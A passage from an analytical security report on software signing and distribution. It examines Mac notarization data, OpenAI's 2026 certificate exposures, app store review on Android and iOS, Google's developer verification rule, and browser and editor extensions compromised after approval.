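Attigah and Igbe's collection of Mac malware includes unsigned files, so it can be used to measure how much malware goes unsigned, which a collection of signed Windows malware can't. They searched VirusTotal for Mac programs that at least five antivirus engines had flagged, and took more from VirusShare's general archives. They also unpacked the programs inside disk images and installers. Of the resulting 44,804 malicious files, 41,655 (93.0%) were unsigned, 280 had certificates that their makers had issued to themselves, and 2,869 had certificates from a trusted authority. About 85% of the files that no engine flagged had a trusted certificate.

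At least 6,270 of the "unsigned" files probably carry an "ad hoc" signature, which contains a hash of the program but no publisher's key or name. These files are for Apple's own processors, on which macOS won't run native code without some kind of signature. *The Mac Malware of 2025* (Wardle, 2026) shows an ad hoc signature on Kitty Stealer, a program that targets Chrome data and cryptocurrency wallets.

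The 93.0% is a share of distinct files, and the share of attacks or infected Macs could be very different. Each file counts once, even if it was downloaded a million times, so a campaign that generates a new file for every victim counts thousands of times. Two families, the stealer AMOS and the ransomware EvilQuest, make up 59% of the malicious files. About 11% of the malicious files are so old that they can't run on any version of macOS since 10.15, when notarization became a general requirement, because they were built for 32-bit Intel or PowerPC processors. The collection contains no malware that consists only of scripts.

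Requiring five detections may also exclude a larger share of signed malware than of unsigned malware, if antivirus engines are slower to flag signed files. Attigah and Igbe give an example, linked to Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, that was on VirusTotal for fifteen months before any engine flagged it. They also found 2,890 files with no detections that shared the code structure of known malware. But the bias would have to be large to change the overall result, because even counting all 559 undetected files with revoked certificates as malware would lower the unsigned share only to 91.8%.

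Apple had revoked the certificates of 816 (28.4%) of the 2,869 malicious files with trusted certificates. This rate isn't comparable to the 17.56% on Windows, because Zhao and colleagues counted certificates there, not files.

Apple revoked the certificates an average of 161 days after issuing them, but the median was one day. It is unlikely that in half of all cases somebody obtained a certificate, signed malware and got caught within a day. Apple may have backdated many revocations to the day of issue, as DigiCert did after its break-in. If so, the average understates how long the certificates were usable.

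Attigah and Igbe also write that some certificates stayed valid for more than 700 days after public detection. But their main example, the Lazarus certificate, was revoked 721 days after it was issued, a week before an antivirus engine first flagged the malware. Another certificate supports the claim better. Apple revoked it in January 2025, almost ten years after a malicious file associated with it appeared on VirusTotal in May 2015. However, the upload doesn't prove that anyone had recognised the file as malware.

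### Why do most attackers not bother?

Most of the unsigned files probably never went through Apple's scan, because Apple requires a Developer ID signature for notarization and relaxes that rule only for older releases. Whether these files are evidence for or against notarization depends on why the attackers left them unsigned.

Perhaps attackers find signing too difficult and risky. They need to pass an identity check to get a Developer ID, and Apple can revoke it and block everything they signed with it. The Eclectic Light Company called notarizing malware "a big gamble", because even a successful submission gives Apple information that helps it detect the malware later. Objective-See's report offers some support for this explanation. Campaigns like the one with the fake Flash update normally used unnotarized files, and macOS blocked them with a warning that only let users cancel or move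 the file to the Trash. If this explanation is right, the 93% suggests that notarization deters attackers from using the easiest way to reach users.

Alternatively, attackers may not need a signature because they can avoid notarization by persuading users to run unsigned software. AMOS, for example, poses as a cracked application or an installer and prompts the user to approve it manually. In 2025, DigitStealer arrived in an unsigned disk image with instructions for bypassing Gatekeeper. Wardle found that stealers were the most common new Mac malware that year. Their developers usually sell them to separate teams, who spread them through fake updates, malicious advertisements and scams that get people to run commands themselves.

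These explanations can both be true, since an attacker presumably compares the price of a certificate with the difficulty of fooling people. Persuasion has more direct evidence because analysts have repeatedly documented how it works. Evidence of deterrence is scarcer because malware that its author abandoned doesn't get reported.

Comparing signed and unsigned versions of the same malware, such as AMOS, which exists in both forms, could help show whether attackers are deterred by the cost of notarization or gain little from it. If a notarized copy infected far more people per thousand downloads than an unsigned one, attackers would have a good reason to notarize, and if they still rarely did, cost would be the likely obstacle. If both copies did equally well, a signature would add little and its price would hardly matter. The study would need a count of the attempts that macOS blocked and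 records of how each infection happened, including whether the user overrode a warning, ran a command or simply opened a notarized app. Apple is best placed to collect this data.

Apple has also created a natural experiment. Until 2024, users could override Gatekeeper by Control-clicking an app. 9to5Mac reported that macOS Sequoia would remove this shortcut and that users would have to go into the system settings instead. Gruber (2024), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, asked whether there was any evidence that the shortcut had been insufficient. He doubted that the inexperienced users Apple wanted to protect knew about it. However, attackers can teach them to use it. If many infections depended on the shortcut, its removal should have pushed attackers towards notarized apps or other tricks. Attigah and Igbe have the date on which each malicious file first appeared on VirusTotal,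 so a monthly breakdown could test whether attackers moved towards notarized apps.

MacSync fits the prediction, though it is only one case. Its earlier versions mostly relied on persuading users to run commands, which the notarized version didn't need to do. But The Hacker News' *MacSync macOS Stealer* (2025) notes that the notarized installer still told users to right-click and open it, a common way around Gatekeeper that notarization had made unnecessary.

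### What happens when a signing key is exposed?

Someone who steals a Mac signing key must also get Apple to notarize each new program, so Apple and the developer can block new malware without immediately revoking the certificate. OpenAI relied on this twice in 2026.

On 31 March, the automated workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and other apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that, judging by the order and timing of events, the malware probably did not copy the certificate. OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised anyway, released its apps again under a new one, and worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old one. It also reviewed all past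 notarizations under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected.

OpenAI announced all this on 10 April but planned to wait until 8 May to revoke the old certificate. Revoking it immediately could have stopped customers from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. OpenAI could wait because new notarizations were blocked, so macOS would by default reject a new fake signed with the old certificate. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

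Notarization also allows a more precise response than revoking a certificate, which could have disabled Mira's genuine release too in the example of her stolen key. Apple keeps an audit trail of the software notarized under each developer's key. A developer who finds unauthorized versions there can work with Apple to revoke only those versions' tickets.

On 13 May, five days after the first deadline, OpenAI announced that it was replacing its certificates again. Malware from the compromised TanStack packages on npm had infected two employees' computers, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The code repositories these employees could access contained signing certificates for Mac, Windows and iPhone apps, and the attackers had copied some credentials from the repositories. OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates. It had been introducing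 new protections since the first incident, but these two computers didn't have them yet. It again blocked new notarizations and gave Mac users a new deadline of 12 June.

Mac users thus had to update their OpenAI apps twice within about two months. AppleInsider described the second update as mandatory, because macOS would stop trusting apps signed with the old certificates. Older versions would also stop receiving updates and support. Users of the Windows and iPhone apps didn't have to do anything.

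No one is known to have tried to notarize a fake OpenAI app, so neither incident tested whether the block would stop a real attacker. The block took effect only after OpenAI had discovered the exposure. Before then, a thief with the certificate could have submitted signed malware, and Apple's scan would have been the only obstacle. Even with the block, a user could override Gatekeeper and open a fake. OpenAI told its customers to ignore installers from emails, messages or advertisements, and to download its apps only from its own pages or through in-app updates.

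## How well has app store review kept malicious apps off phones?

Phone users have less freedom than Mac users, who can choose to open software that Apple has never checked. Apple tightly controls where iPhone apps come from, and Android by default installs apps only from Google's store, Google Play. Both companies review apps before listing them. The best independent evidence dates from 2019 and covers only Android. It suggests that Google's review worked, because apps from Google Play were less likely to be unwanted than apps from most other sources, although Google Play still delivered two thirds of the unwanted apps that people installed.

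### Several protections at once

Android won't install an unsigned app, but developers don't need a certificate authority to sign one. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) explains that nearly all apps use certificates their developers made themselves. Android accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed version. If Mira turned her invoice skill into a phone app, a stranger couldn't update it, but the signature wouldn't prove her identity.

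Some developers sign their apps with the sample test keys published in Android's source code, though anyone can use them. Kotzias and colleagues found apps signed with these keys on 1.83 million of the 12.2 million phones they studied. Some of these apps used the identifiers of WhatsApp and Minecraft. Google Play rejects anything signed with the sample keys, so the apps must have come from elsewhere. Apple, by contrast, signs each App Store app itself after vetting it.

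Besides signing, both systems run each app in a sandbox and require the user's permission for it to use things like the camera or the contact list. After release, Google and Apple can remove an app from the store and disable it on phones that already have it. Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, also checks apps from outside Google Play, and it flagged 27 million of them as malicious in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps*.

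Because these layers work together, a low infection rate doesn't show which of them is responsible. Signing alone can't explain it, at least on Android, where malicious apps also have valid signatures.

### Google Play compared with other sources

Kotzias and colleagues used records from a large antivirus company's customers, covering 34.6 million different app files from June to September 2019. They looked up 4.6 million of the files on VirusTotal and called a file unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. This category includes both malware and potentially unwanted programs. For 412.6 million installs, they could also identify which program installed the app and check that program's signing key to avoid mistaking a fake store app for the real store.

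| How the app arrived | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of distinct files | Risk per install, relative to Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Backup or transfer from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Package installer, mostly by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | About 20 |
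| Phone maker's or carrier's own apps | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | About 20 |
| Web browser | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% | Unknown |

(The last column divides each source's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs, and compares the result with Google Play's.)

Google Play was one of the safest sources of apps but also the largest source of unwanted ones, because most installs came from it. It supplied 87.2% of all installs and 67.5% of unwanted installs, so its installs were less likely than average to be unwanted. The other sources had a worse rate, but they were so small that together they accounted for only a third of unwanted installs.

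Kotzias and colleagues conclude that other app stores were about five times as risky as Google Play when they count each distinct file once, no matter how many people installed it. Per install, the other stores were only 2.4 times as risky, which suggests that the unwanted apps that got into Google Play were relatively popular. Necro, the most common malware in the study, was on 680,000 phones. Researchers had found it in CamScanner, a popular Google Play app whose developers blamed an advertising component from another company.

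The share of unwanted files in rival stores varied widely, from 0.7% in Amazon's and 1.2% in Samsung's to 10.5% in Bazaar, an Iranian store, and 11.7% in Huawei's. So stores run by companies other than Google can also be fairly safe. The researchers credit Google's vetting for its low rate, although the stores also serve different countries and may attract different developers.

The study has weaknesses. All the phones had antivirus software, and China and several other large countries were underrepresented. The researchers had VirusTotal reports for only 13% of the files, so they probably missed some unwanted apps. They may also have counted some harmless apps as unwanted, because the second most common "family" was Jiagu, a code-disguising tool that legitimate developers can also use.

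More importantly, the data are seven years old, so the rates show how Google Play compared with its rivals then, not today's risk. Later research has been narrower. *One Size Does not Fit All* (2023) estimates how the risk of encountering malicious apps differs between types of Android user, and *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compares Google Play with other sources only for parental control apps.

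### Was it the review or the sandbox?

Android's sandbox and permission rules apply to ordinary apps wherever they come from, and every app in the table had a signature, so neither the rules nor signing seems able to explain why files from web browsers were six times as likely to be unwanted as files from Google Play. Review and Google's removal of bad apps from the store are a better explanation. They may not be the whole explanation, since people who install apps from elsewhere may be looking for riskier software, and criminals presumably prefer whichever channel is easiest for them.

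The sandbox matters more once an app is installed. Kotzias and colleagues found that 18.3% of phones encountered at least one unwanted app in four months, but they didn't measure the damage. They point out that the rate was no better than on Windows. A 2014 study of a large company's computers found detections on 15% of them over four months. The sandbox may still have limited the damage on phones, because an adware app there can show advertisements but normally can't read a banking app's files, whereas a program on an ordinary computer can often read everything its user can.

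Privileges also matter within Android. Some preinstalled apps are signed with the phone maker's system key, which gives them powers that other apps don't have, and users can't uninstall them. These apps were responsible for 4.1% of installs but 9% of unwanted installs.

Separating the effect of review from that of the sandbox would require running apps that passed the same review with and without a sandbox, then comparing the losses. Phone companies are unlikely to run that experiment. Many agent extensions run without a sandbox, so even a review as good as Google's would leave their users more exposed than phone users.

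Comparisons between iPhones and Android phones are even harder to interpret. Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps*, which argues against sideloading (installing apps from outside the official store), cites a finding that Android devices had 15 to 47 times more malware infections than iPhones over four years. But the two systems also differ in app review, sandboxing, number of users and how easily users can sideload apps. Apple also had a commercial interest in crediting its control of the store for the difference.

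### Rejected apps and banned developers

Both companies publish figures on how many apps and developers they turn away. In 2025 Apple's reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions and rejected over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, according to iClarified (2026). Apple (2026) adds that it closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and refused more than 138,000 applications to become a developer. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives three years of figures for Google Play:

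| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps blocked before publication | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |

These figures don't measure how many bad apps got through. The number of rejections depends on both how many bad apps developers submit and what share of them reviewers catch. Google would have reported the same 1.75 million rejections for 2025 whether developers had submitted 1.8 million bad apps and 50,000 got through, or had submitted 3.5 million and half got through.

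The fall since 2024 is just as ambiguous. Google attributes it partly to greater use of AI in app review, which may have deterred criminals from trying. But the number would also fall if reviewers were missing more malicious apps.

The totals also mix malware with milder offences. Google's figure covers every kind of policy violation, and Apple blocked 443,000 submissions for privacy violations. A developer who keeps resubmitting a rejected app may add to the count several times.

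Removals after listing come closer to measuring failure. Patel (2026), in *Over 2 million apps pulled by Google and Apple*, reports that the two companies deleted millions of apps that had passed their filters. But a removal shows only that a store eventually found a problem, which may not have been malware. Kotzias and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly half of all apps disappeared from Google Play within two years, often because of privacy violations. It would be better to have outsiders examine a random sample of listed apps and to count how many installs each bad app had before its removal.

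### Apps that got through

Without such a sample, the public evidence consists mostly of cases that outsiders happened to find. In October 2026, a Reddit user asked about a suspicious copy of Chrome, Google's own browser, on Google Play. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Yikes* that the fake had more than 100,000 downloads and that its developer, "Hizbartech", had paid to put it at the top of search results for "Chrome". Google had removed it by 14 October. Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *Google Play Removes Chrome Impersonator With 100K+ Downloads* that the download count is cumulative. It therefore can't show whether Google took days or months to act. The store displayed the developer's name, but users had to spot the mismatch themselves, as with the pizza company's Photoshop on Windows.

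A week earlier, McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) had identified more than 1,900 adware apps in a single campaign. Adware usually does less harm than a program that steals passwords, but the number of apps shows that Google's review missed the same campaign many times.

In September the antivirus company Bitdefender found thousands of suspicious apps in Early Access, a section of Google Play for apps that developers haven't fully released. Ahmed (2026), in *Google Play Early Access Abused by Thousands of Suspicious Android Apps*, lists fake rewards, misleading utilities and imitations of known brands among them. Collins (2026), in *Watch out, Google Play’s Early Access could become a breeding ground*, notes that Early Access listings have no public ratings or reviews, so users can't warn one another there. "Suspicious" is a weaker finding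 than "malicious", so these apps shouldn't all be counted as malware.

Apple's review has failed too. The company recently removed the app Freecash for "bait-and-switch" behaviour, in which an app differs from what its developer presented. Apple caught nearly 59,000 such apps in 2025. iClarified lists them among the rejections but also describes them as removed, so it is unclear how many reached users before Apple caught them.

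### Android's new identity check

Android's signatures don't link a developer's key to a name, but Google is now adding that link. Under its developer verification rule, announced in August 2025, developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps. According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, they must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, provide government identification, prove they have the signing key and list the identifiers of all current and future apps. Google doesn't review what the apps do, so registration resembles getting a certificate from a certificate authority, except that only Google can grant it.

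The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google (2025) had planned to apply it to every app installed on a certified Android device there, but clarified the day before the launch that the first stage would cover only participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout will begin in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi. Google will then extend it to all other sources over several months. The rule applies to devices running Android 7 or newer, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026).

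Users can still install unregistered apps, either with a developer tool called ADB or through what Google calls the "advanced flow". For the advanced flow, the user turns on a developer setting, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits 24 hours and confirms the choice again. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains that the restart cuts off a scammer who is on a call with the user or controlling the device remotely, and that the wait gives the victim time to think. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing government ID and share their apps with up to 50 devices.

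To justify the rule, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) cites an internal analysis that found "over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play". Google doesn't explain whether this compares numbers of apps, numbers of installs or rates. Kotzias and colleagues found much smaller differences in 2019, though they also counted adware and other unwanted programs. Google's result may also depend on how it measures malware. If Google used its own scanner, Google Play would look clean even if it contained plenty of malware that the scanner couldn't recognise, because Google would already have removed most of what the scanner could.

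Even if the figure is right and sideloading is risky, that doesn't show that identity checks would make it safer. Google argues that anonymity lets the same people spread harm repeatedly, and there is some support for this. Kotzias and colleagues found that one publisher of unwanted apps, iMobLife, used at least six Google Play accounts under different names, so its other apps could stay available if Google removed some. Verification could make that harder, but Fox Tempest opened hundreds of Microsoft signing accounts despite a detailed identity check.

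Google Play's record is also discouraging. Google (2026) reported in June that most developers on Google Play had verified their identity and that over 99% of their apps were registered. The fake Chrome and the adware campaign came to light on Google Play four months later.

The first stage of the rule can't show whether verification reduces sideloaded malware, because it excludes apps downloaded from the web. Once the rule covers those apps, Google could publish how much malware Play Protect finds in each country before and after the change.

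### The dispute over verification

Independent stores and developers object more to Google's role than to the security argument. F-Droid, a non-profit store for open-source apps, warned that the rule could end it. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that F-Droid reviews its apps to keep out advertising and trackers. Its developers could lose the normal installation process for apps that F-Droid has reviewed, while an adware maker with valid identification could register.

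More than thirty organizations have signed an open letter against the programme, according to Nextcloud, a software company that signed it. According to It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*, the signatories argue that Google is overreaching into other companies' distribution channels, that registration is a barrier for independent developers and researchers, and that a central database of developers invites surveillance and government access. The campaign has urged developers not to register.

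EFF, a digital rights group that also signed, argues that compulsory registration could give Google a new way to protect its monopoly. Google announced the rule while fighting a court order, in a case brought by Epic Games, that would stop it from punishing developers who use rival app stores.

Google has answered some of these objections. It developed the advanced flow after power users complained, created the free accounts for hobbyists, and published a guide for developers who use open-source registries. A user can permit unregistered apps indefinitely after the one-day wait, so Keep Android Open's claim that Google will "irrevocably" block users from running the software they choose is out of date.

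Google also says that registered apps now make up over 99% of Android installs, so the boycott evidently hasn't spread to the most popular apps. But the figure counts installs, so a developer with fifty users barely affects it, and such developers are the most likely to depend on F-Droid or their own websites.

None of these concessions reduces Google's control. It still decides who can distribute apps through the normal installation process, including through competing stores, and it keeps records of their identities. That control could also make the rule effective against a known malware author, because Google could block the author's apps from every source at once, while an independent store can only remove them from its own catalogue.

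## Why do browser and editor extensions turn malicious after approval?

Browser and editor extensions resemble agent extensions more closely than phone apps do. A phone app normally can't read another app's data, but a browser extension, such as an ad blocker or a grammar checker, can often read every page its user opens, including webmail and online banking. Editor extensions add features to the programs developers write code in, and they can usually reach the files and passwords on the developer's computer. Both kinds work inside accounts the user has already logged in to and usually update themselves without asking, and many come from small publishers.

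An attacker has good reason to prefer an existing extension to a new one. People have already installed it and granted its permissions, so a harmful update can reach all of them without the attacker having to persuade anyone. The attacker may steal the publisher's access, buy the listing, or have owned the extension from the start and waited to make it harmful.

The signature looks the same in all these cases because Google signs every extension in the Chrome Web Store with a key that it holds. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that this happens automatically on upload, so anyone with access to a publisher's dashboard can submit a package for signing. A valid signature shows that the file came through Google's store and has not changed since, but not who uploaded it.

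### How many people have installed a harmful extension?

Google doesn't archive the extensions it deletes, so *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) relied on ChromeStats, a service that has recorded the store's contents daily since July 2020. By May 2023, Google had removed 10,426 extensions for malware and 15,404 for breaking the store's policies. By the paper's count, these extensions and 184 others with known security flaws had 346 million users in total, 280 million of whom had a malicious extension.

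These are installations rather than people, so someone with three malicious extensions counts three times. On the other hand, anyone who had already uninstalled an extension is missing, because the store's figures cover only browsers active in the previous week and the researchers used the figure at the time of removal. Exposure was also very uneven. Malicious extensions averaged 27,000 users, but only a quarter had more than 5,000, so that quarter must account for over four fifths of the total.

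The malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. One of them, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. The researchers call their figures a lower bound, since the malicious code may have been added before the last update. For some extensions the figure could be too high, because Chrome's older rules let an extension load new code without an update, so it could have turned malicious later.

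The study can't show how many of these extensions were harmless when Google approved them, and many probably weren't. In one group of 863 extensions that shared the same code, most were wallpapers for new browser tabs, and Google removed almost all of the group for malware within five days in October 2020. Nearly 60% of all extensions in the store had never been updated, so malicious updates can't be common for the typical extension, but they matter because they can reach many users at once.

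Google also seems to have missed some extensions that should have been easy to catch. The researchers found nine screenshot extensions with an identical background script, which does an extension's main work. Google removed three of them for policy violations on separate dates between January and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. Comparing extensions with code it had already rejected could have flagged the others after the first removal. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), which uses similarity between extensions to assess Google's vetting, described the effectiveness of that vetting as unexplored.

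Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) reports that less than 1% of all installs from the store in 2024 "were found to include malware". This is compatible with the 280 million figure, which adds up existing users over almost three years, whereas Google's figure is a share of new installs.

However, Google's figure is a poor measure of malicious updates because it counts only that year's installs. Suppose an extension gathers 300,000 users over five years and turns malicious on 1 July, and another 20,000 people install it by December. The year's count of malicious installs would include those 20,000 and perhaps a few earlier ones, although the update reached all 300,000 existing users. Google also published the figure in June 2024, when much of that year's malware may still have been undiscovered. If malicious extensions took about as long to catch as those in Hsu and colleagues'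 data, many would not have been found until 2025.

### Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data, partly through a Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024 a phishing email led one of its employees to authorise an outside application, which gave an attacker access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the attacker added malicious code to a clean copy of the extension and uploaded it as a new version, which passed Google's review and replaced the original. The code mainly targeted Facebook advertising accounts.

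The malicious version was active for about 25 hours, from 01:32 UTC on 25 December to 02:50 the next day, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords*. Cyberhaven detected it after 22 hours and removed it from the store within another hour. Browsers may have needed the remaining two hours to fetch a replacement.

Cyberhaven was one of many targets. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) gave an early figure for the number of users. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites an investigation that identified over 30 other potentially compromised extensions, with more than 2.6 million users in total. A list from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore includes several AI assistants. There must have been fewer victims than users, because a browser had to install the malicious version before it was withdrawn.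 In Cyberhaven's case, the user also had to visit Facebook while logged in.

Exactly a year later, attackers published a malicious version of Trust Wallet, a browser extension that holds cryptocurrency. Trust Wallet believes that an earlier attack on npm packages had exposed its source code and the key it used to publish to Google's store. The attackers bypassed the company's manual release review by uploading directly to Google. The malicious version passed Google's review and was published automatically. Users who logged in between 24 and 26 December 2025 were at risk, and the attackers drained about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallets. The first public reports of stolen funds came on 25 December.

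A Chrome publishing credential can expose more than one product because it covers every extension under the same publisher account, according to Extension.js, a toolkit for building extensions.

### ShadyPanda and patient owners

When the publisher is the attacker, there is no honest publisher with reason to raise the alarm, as there was at Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet. In December 2025 the security company Koi described a group it calls ShadyPanda, which controlled five extensions that had behaved normally for years. Three of them dated from 2018 or 2019. The best known, Clean Master, had over 200,000 installs and Google's "Featured" and "Verified" badges.

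In mid-2024, a group issued an update that turned five of its browser extensions, which had more than 300,000 users in total, into spyware. The extensions recorded every website their users visited and checked a server each hour for new code to run. The signature correctly identified the publisher, since the same group had uploaded the new version. The malware came to light more than a year later.

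Koi's headline total of 4.3 million infected users includes users of five more extensions from the same publisher in Microsoft's Edge store. All five were still available when Koi published its report. Koi first describes all five as collecting browsing data but later calls only two "comprehensive spyware". One of those two, WeTab, had 3 million installs, so the total could be too high by up to a million. The campaign's "seven years" also include a long harmless period, because the earliest abuse Koi dates was in 2023.

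Later that month, Koi published another report, on an actor that had infected 8.8 million browsers. Malpedia, a malware catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists both reports under ShadyPanda, so the two totals probably overlap.

Malicious updates can reach Chrome users even when Google reviews them. Koi, which sells extension monitoring, blames stores for reviewing extensions at submission and then ignoring them. But Google's *Update your Chrome Web Store item* tells developers to submit each new version for review, and the malicious versions of the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions both went through that review. Google also says it periodically compares what published extensions do with their stated purpose. If it does, its main problem is that reviews miss malware, which is harder to fix than a missing review.

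An attacker can buy an extension that already has users instead of spending years building an audience. The Chrome store's dashboard has long let developers transfer a listing to another account, according to the Chromium Blog. If Mira's invoice skill were a Chrome extension and she sold it, the buyer would get her users along with the code, and Google would sign the buyer's first update just as it had signed hers. For example, the developer of The Great Suspender, which put idle browser tabs to sleep, sold it in 2020, and Google removed it as malware in February 2021. Hsu and colleagues didn't measure changes of ownership, so their data can't show how often a sale ends this way.

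### Editor extensions

Developers are attractive targets because their computers often hold the credentials for publishing other software. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has its own extension marketplace. Related editors such as Cursor use Open VSX, a registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation.

In October 2025 the security company Wiz found that developers had accidentally exposed publishing tokens for both marketplaces in public code repositories, according to The Hacker News (2025). Attackers used some of the leaked tokens in a campaign known as GlassWorm. They compromised seven Open VSX extensions on 17 October, and ten extensions were still spreading malware two days later, according to Truesec's *GlassWorm*. The malware stole developers' credentials and targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

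Truesec reports 35,800 total downloads and calls GlassWorm a self-propagating worm. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) disputes both points, arguing that bots had inflated the download count and that the malware didn't spread by itself, although attackers could use the stolen credentials to reach more extensions. The foundation considered the incident closed on 21 October, but Koi announced a new wave on 6 November.

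The next attack was much shorter but did serious damage. Nx Console, an editor extension for users of the Nx build tools, had more than 2.2 million installs, according to *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026). On 11 May 2026, malware from the TanStack compromise that also reached OpenAI stole an Nx contributor's GitHub token. A week later, an attacker used that contributor's identity to publish a version of Nx Console that collected passwords, keys and access tokens.

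Jack Hsu's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how Nx discovered a malicious version of its extension. The version had passed Microsoft's automated checks, which included a signing check and a basic malware scan. Six minutes after the upload, a maintainer received the marketplace's routine email about a new release they weren't expecting, and withdrew the version 11 minutes later. Open VSX doesn't send such emails. The maintainer thought to check it only afterwards, and the malicious version stayed there for 36 minutes.

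Microsoft counted 28 installs and Open VSX counted 41 downloads, while Nx recorded about 6,000 activations in its own data. Jack Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates, in which case Nx's figure is probably the most realistic. One victim worked at GitHub. The attacker used that employee's device to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026).

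| Case | What the signature or login truthfully showed | Known reach | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | Upload through the publisher's account | Part of the company's customer base | 22 hours |
| ShadyPanda's five older extensions, from mid-2024 | Upload by the usual publisher | Over 300,000 users | More than a year |
| GlassWorm, October 2025 | Upload with a valid publishing token | 35,800 downloads, disputed | Some still live after two days |
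| Trust Wallet, December 2025 | Upload with the publisher's key | 2,520 wallets drained | About a day |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | Upload as a real contributor | 28 installs to about 6,000 activations | 6 minutes |

There are too few cases to give a useful average, and they include only the ones that somebody noticed. But the difference between ShadyPanda and the takeovers is large, plausibly because a publisher can recognise a release it didn't make without analysing the code. When the publisher is dishonest, someone else has to find the harmful behaviour.

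### What have the stores changed?

Since 2016, Mozilla has required extensions for ordinary versions of Firefox to carry its signature, even when developers distribute them themselves. This makes it harder for other programs to slip an unsigned extension into the browser. The requirement doesn't help if a publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account, submits a malicious version and Mozilla signs it.

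In May 2025, Google addressed stolen accounts by letting developers give it a public key and sign each upload with the matching private key. For developers who opt in, Google rejects any upload without a valid signature and repackages the rest with the store's key. With this protection, the attacker who got into Cyberhaven's store account would also have needed the private key to publish a malicious update.

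Trust Wallet's malicious version came out seven months after Google introduced the option to require a developer's own signature on uploads. Trust Wallet mentions only a leaked publishing key, which should not have been enough to publish the update if the company had opted in and stored its signing key separately. If it kept both keys together, the signing key could have leaked too. Outsiders can't easily tell how many developers use the option, because the published package carries the store's signature either way. The option also can't stop a group like ShadyPanda, which would hold the signing key itself, or a malicious buyer who gets the key from an extension's seller.

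Google also restricts where an extension's code can come from. Extensions could previously download and run code from elsewhere, but Manifest V3, a set of rules introduced in November 2020, requires developers to put all code in the package. New behaviour should then require a new version, which the store can review. Adoption was slow, and 62% of extensions still used the older rules in July 2023. The ban on outside code may not be fully effective either. ShadyPanda's extensions downloaded new code every hour, and at least some of them were probably subject to the ban, because Koi's description includes a component specific to Manifest V3.

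Open VSX responded to the leaked tokens by shortening their lifetimes and giving them a recognisable prefix so scanners can find them in public code. It also announced automated scans of extensions at publication. In May 2026, its scan of the malicious Nx Console took three minutes and did not block the extension.

When Google removes an extension from the store and considers the risk severe, it also disables the extension in every browser that has it installed, as it can with phone apps.

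Google has also changed the information it gives users. In June 2024 it recommended looking at badges and ratings before installing an extension. Clean Master had both badges when it turned malicious around that time. In August 2026 Google announced that it would drop the "Featured" badge later that year because higher standards across the store had made it less meaningful (Bay, 2026, *Chrome Web Store updates*). Google now encourages developers to treat ratings as the strongest signal of quality, but they are a weak signal of safety. Among rated extensions in Hsu and colleagues' data, malicious ones had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for those not known to be harmful.

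In the same announcement, Google set a default limit of two extensions per publisher, partly to cope with a surge in submissions that had lengthened review times. This could hinder mass publishing. One developer in Hsu and colleagues' data had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store. But the limit doesn't require existing extensions to be removed, and it doesn't stop someone from taking over a single popular extension.

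Release notifications have a better documented success. The Nx Console attack on Microsoft's marketplace ended because the maintainer noticed an ordinary notification email. Jack Hsu acknowledges that this depended on luck, since the maintainer could easily have missed it. Nx now requires a second person to approve each release before publication, and Cyberhaven now forwards all emails from the Chrome Web Store to its security team.

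## Does build provenance stop malicious releases in package registries?

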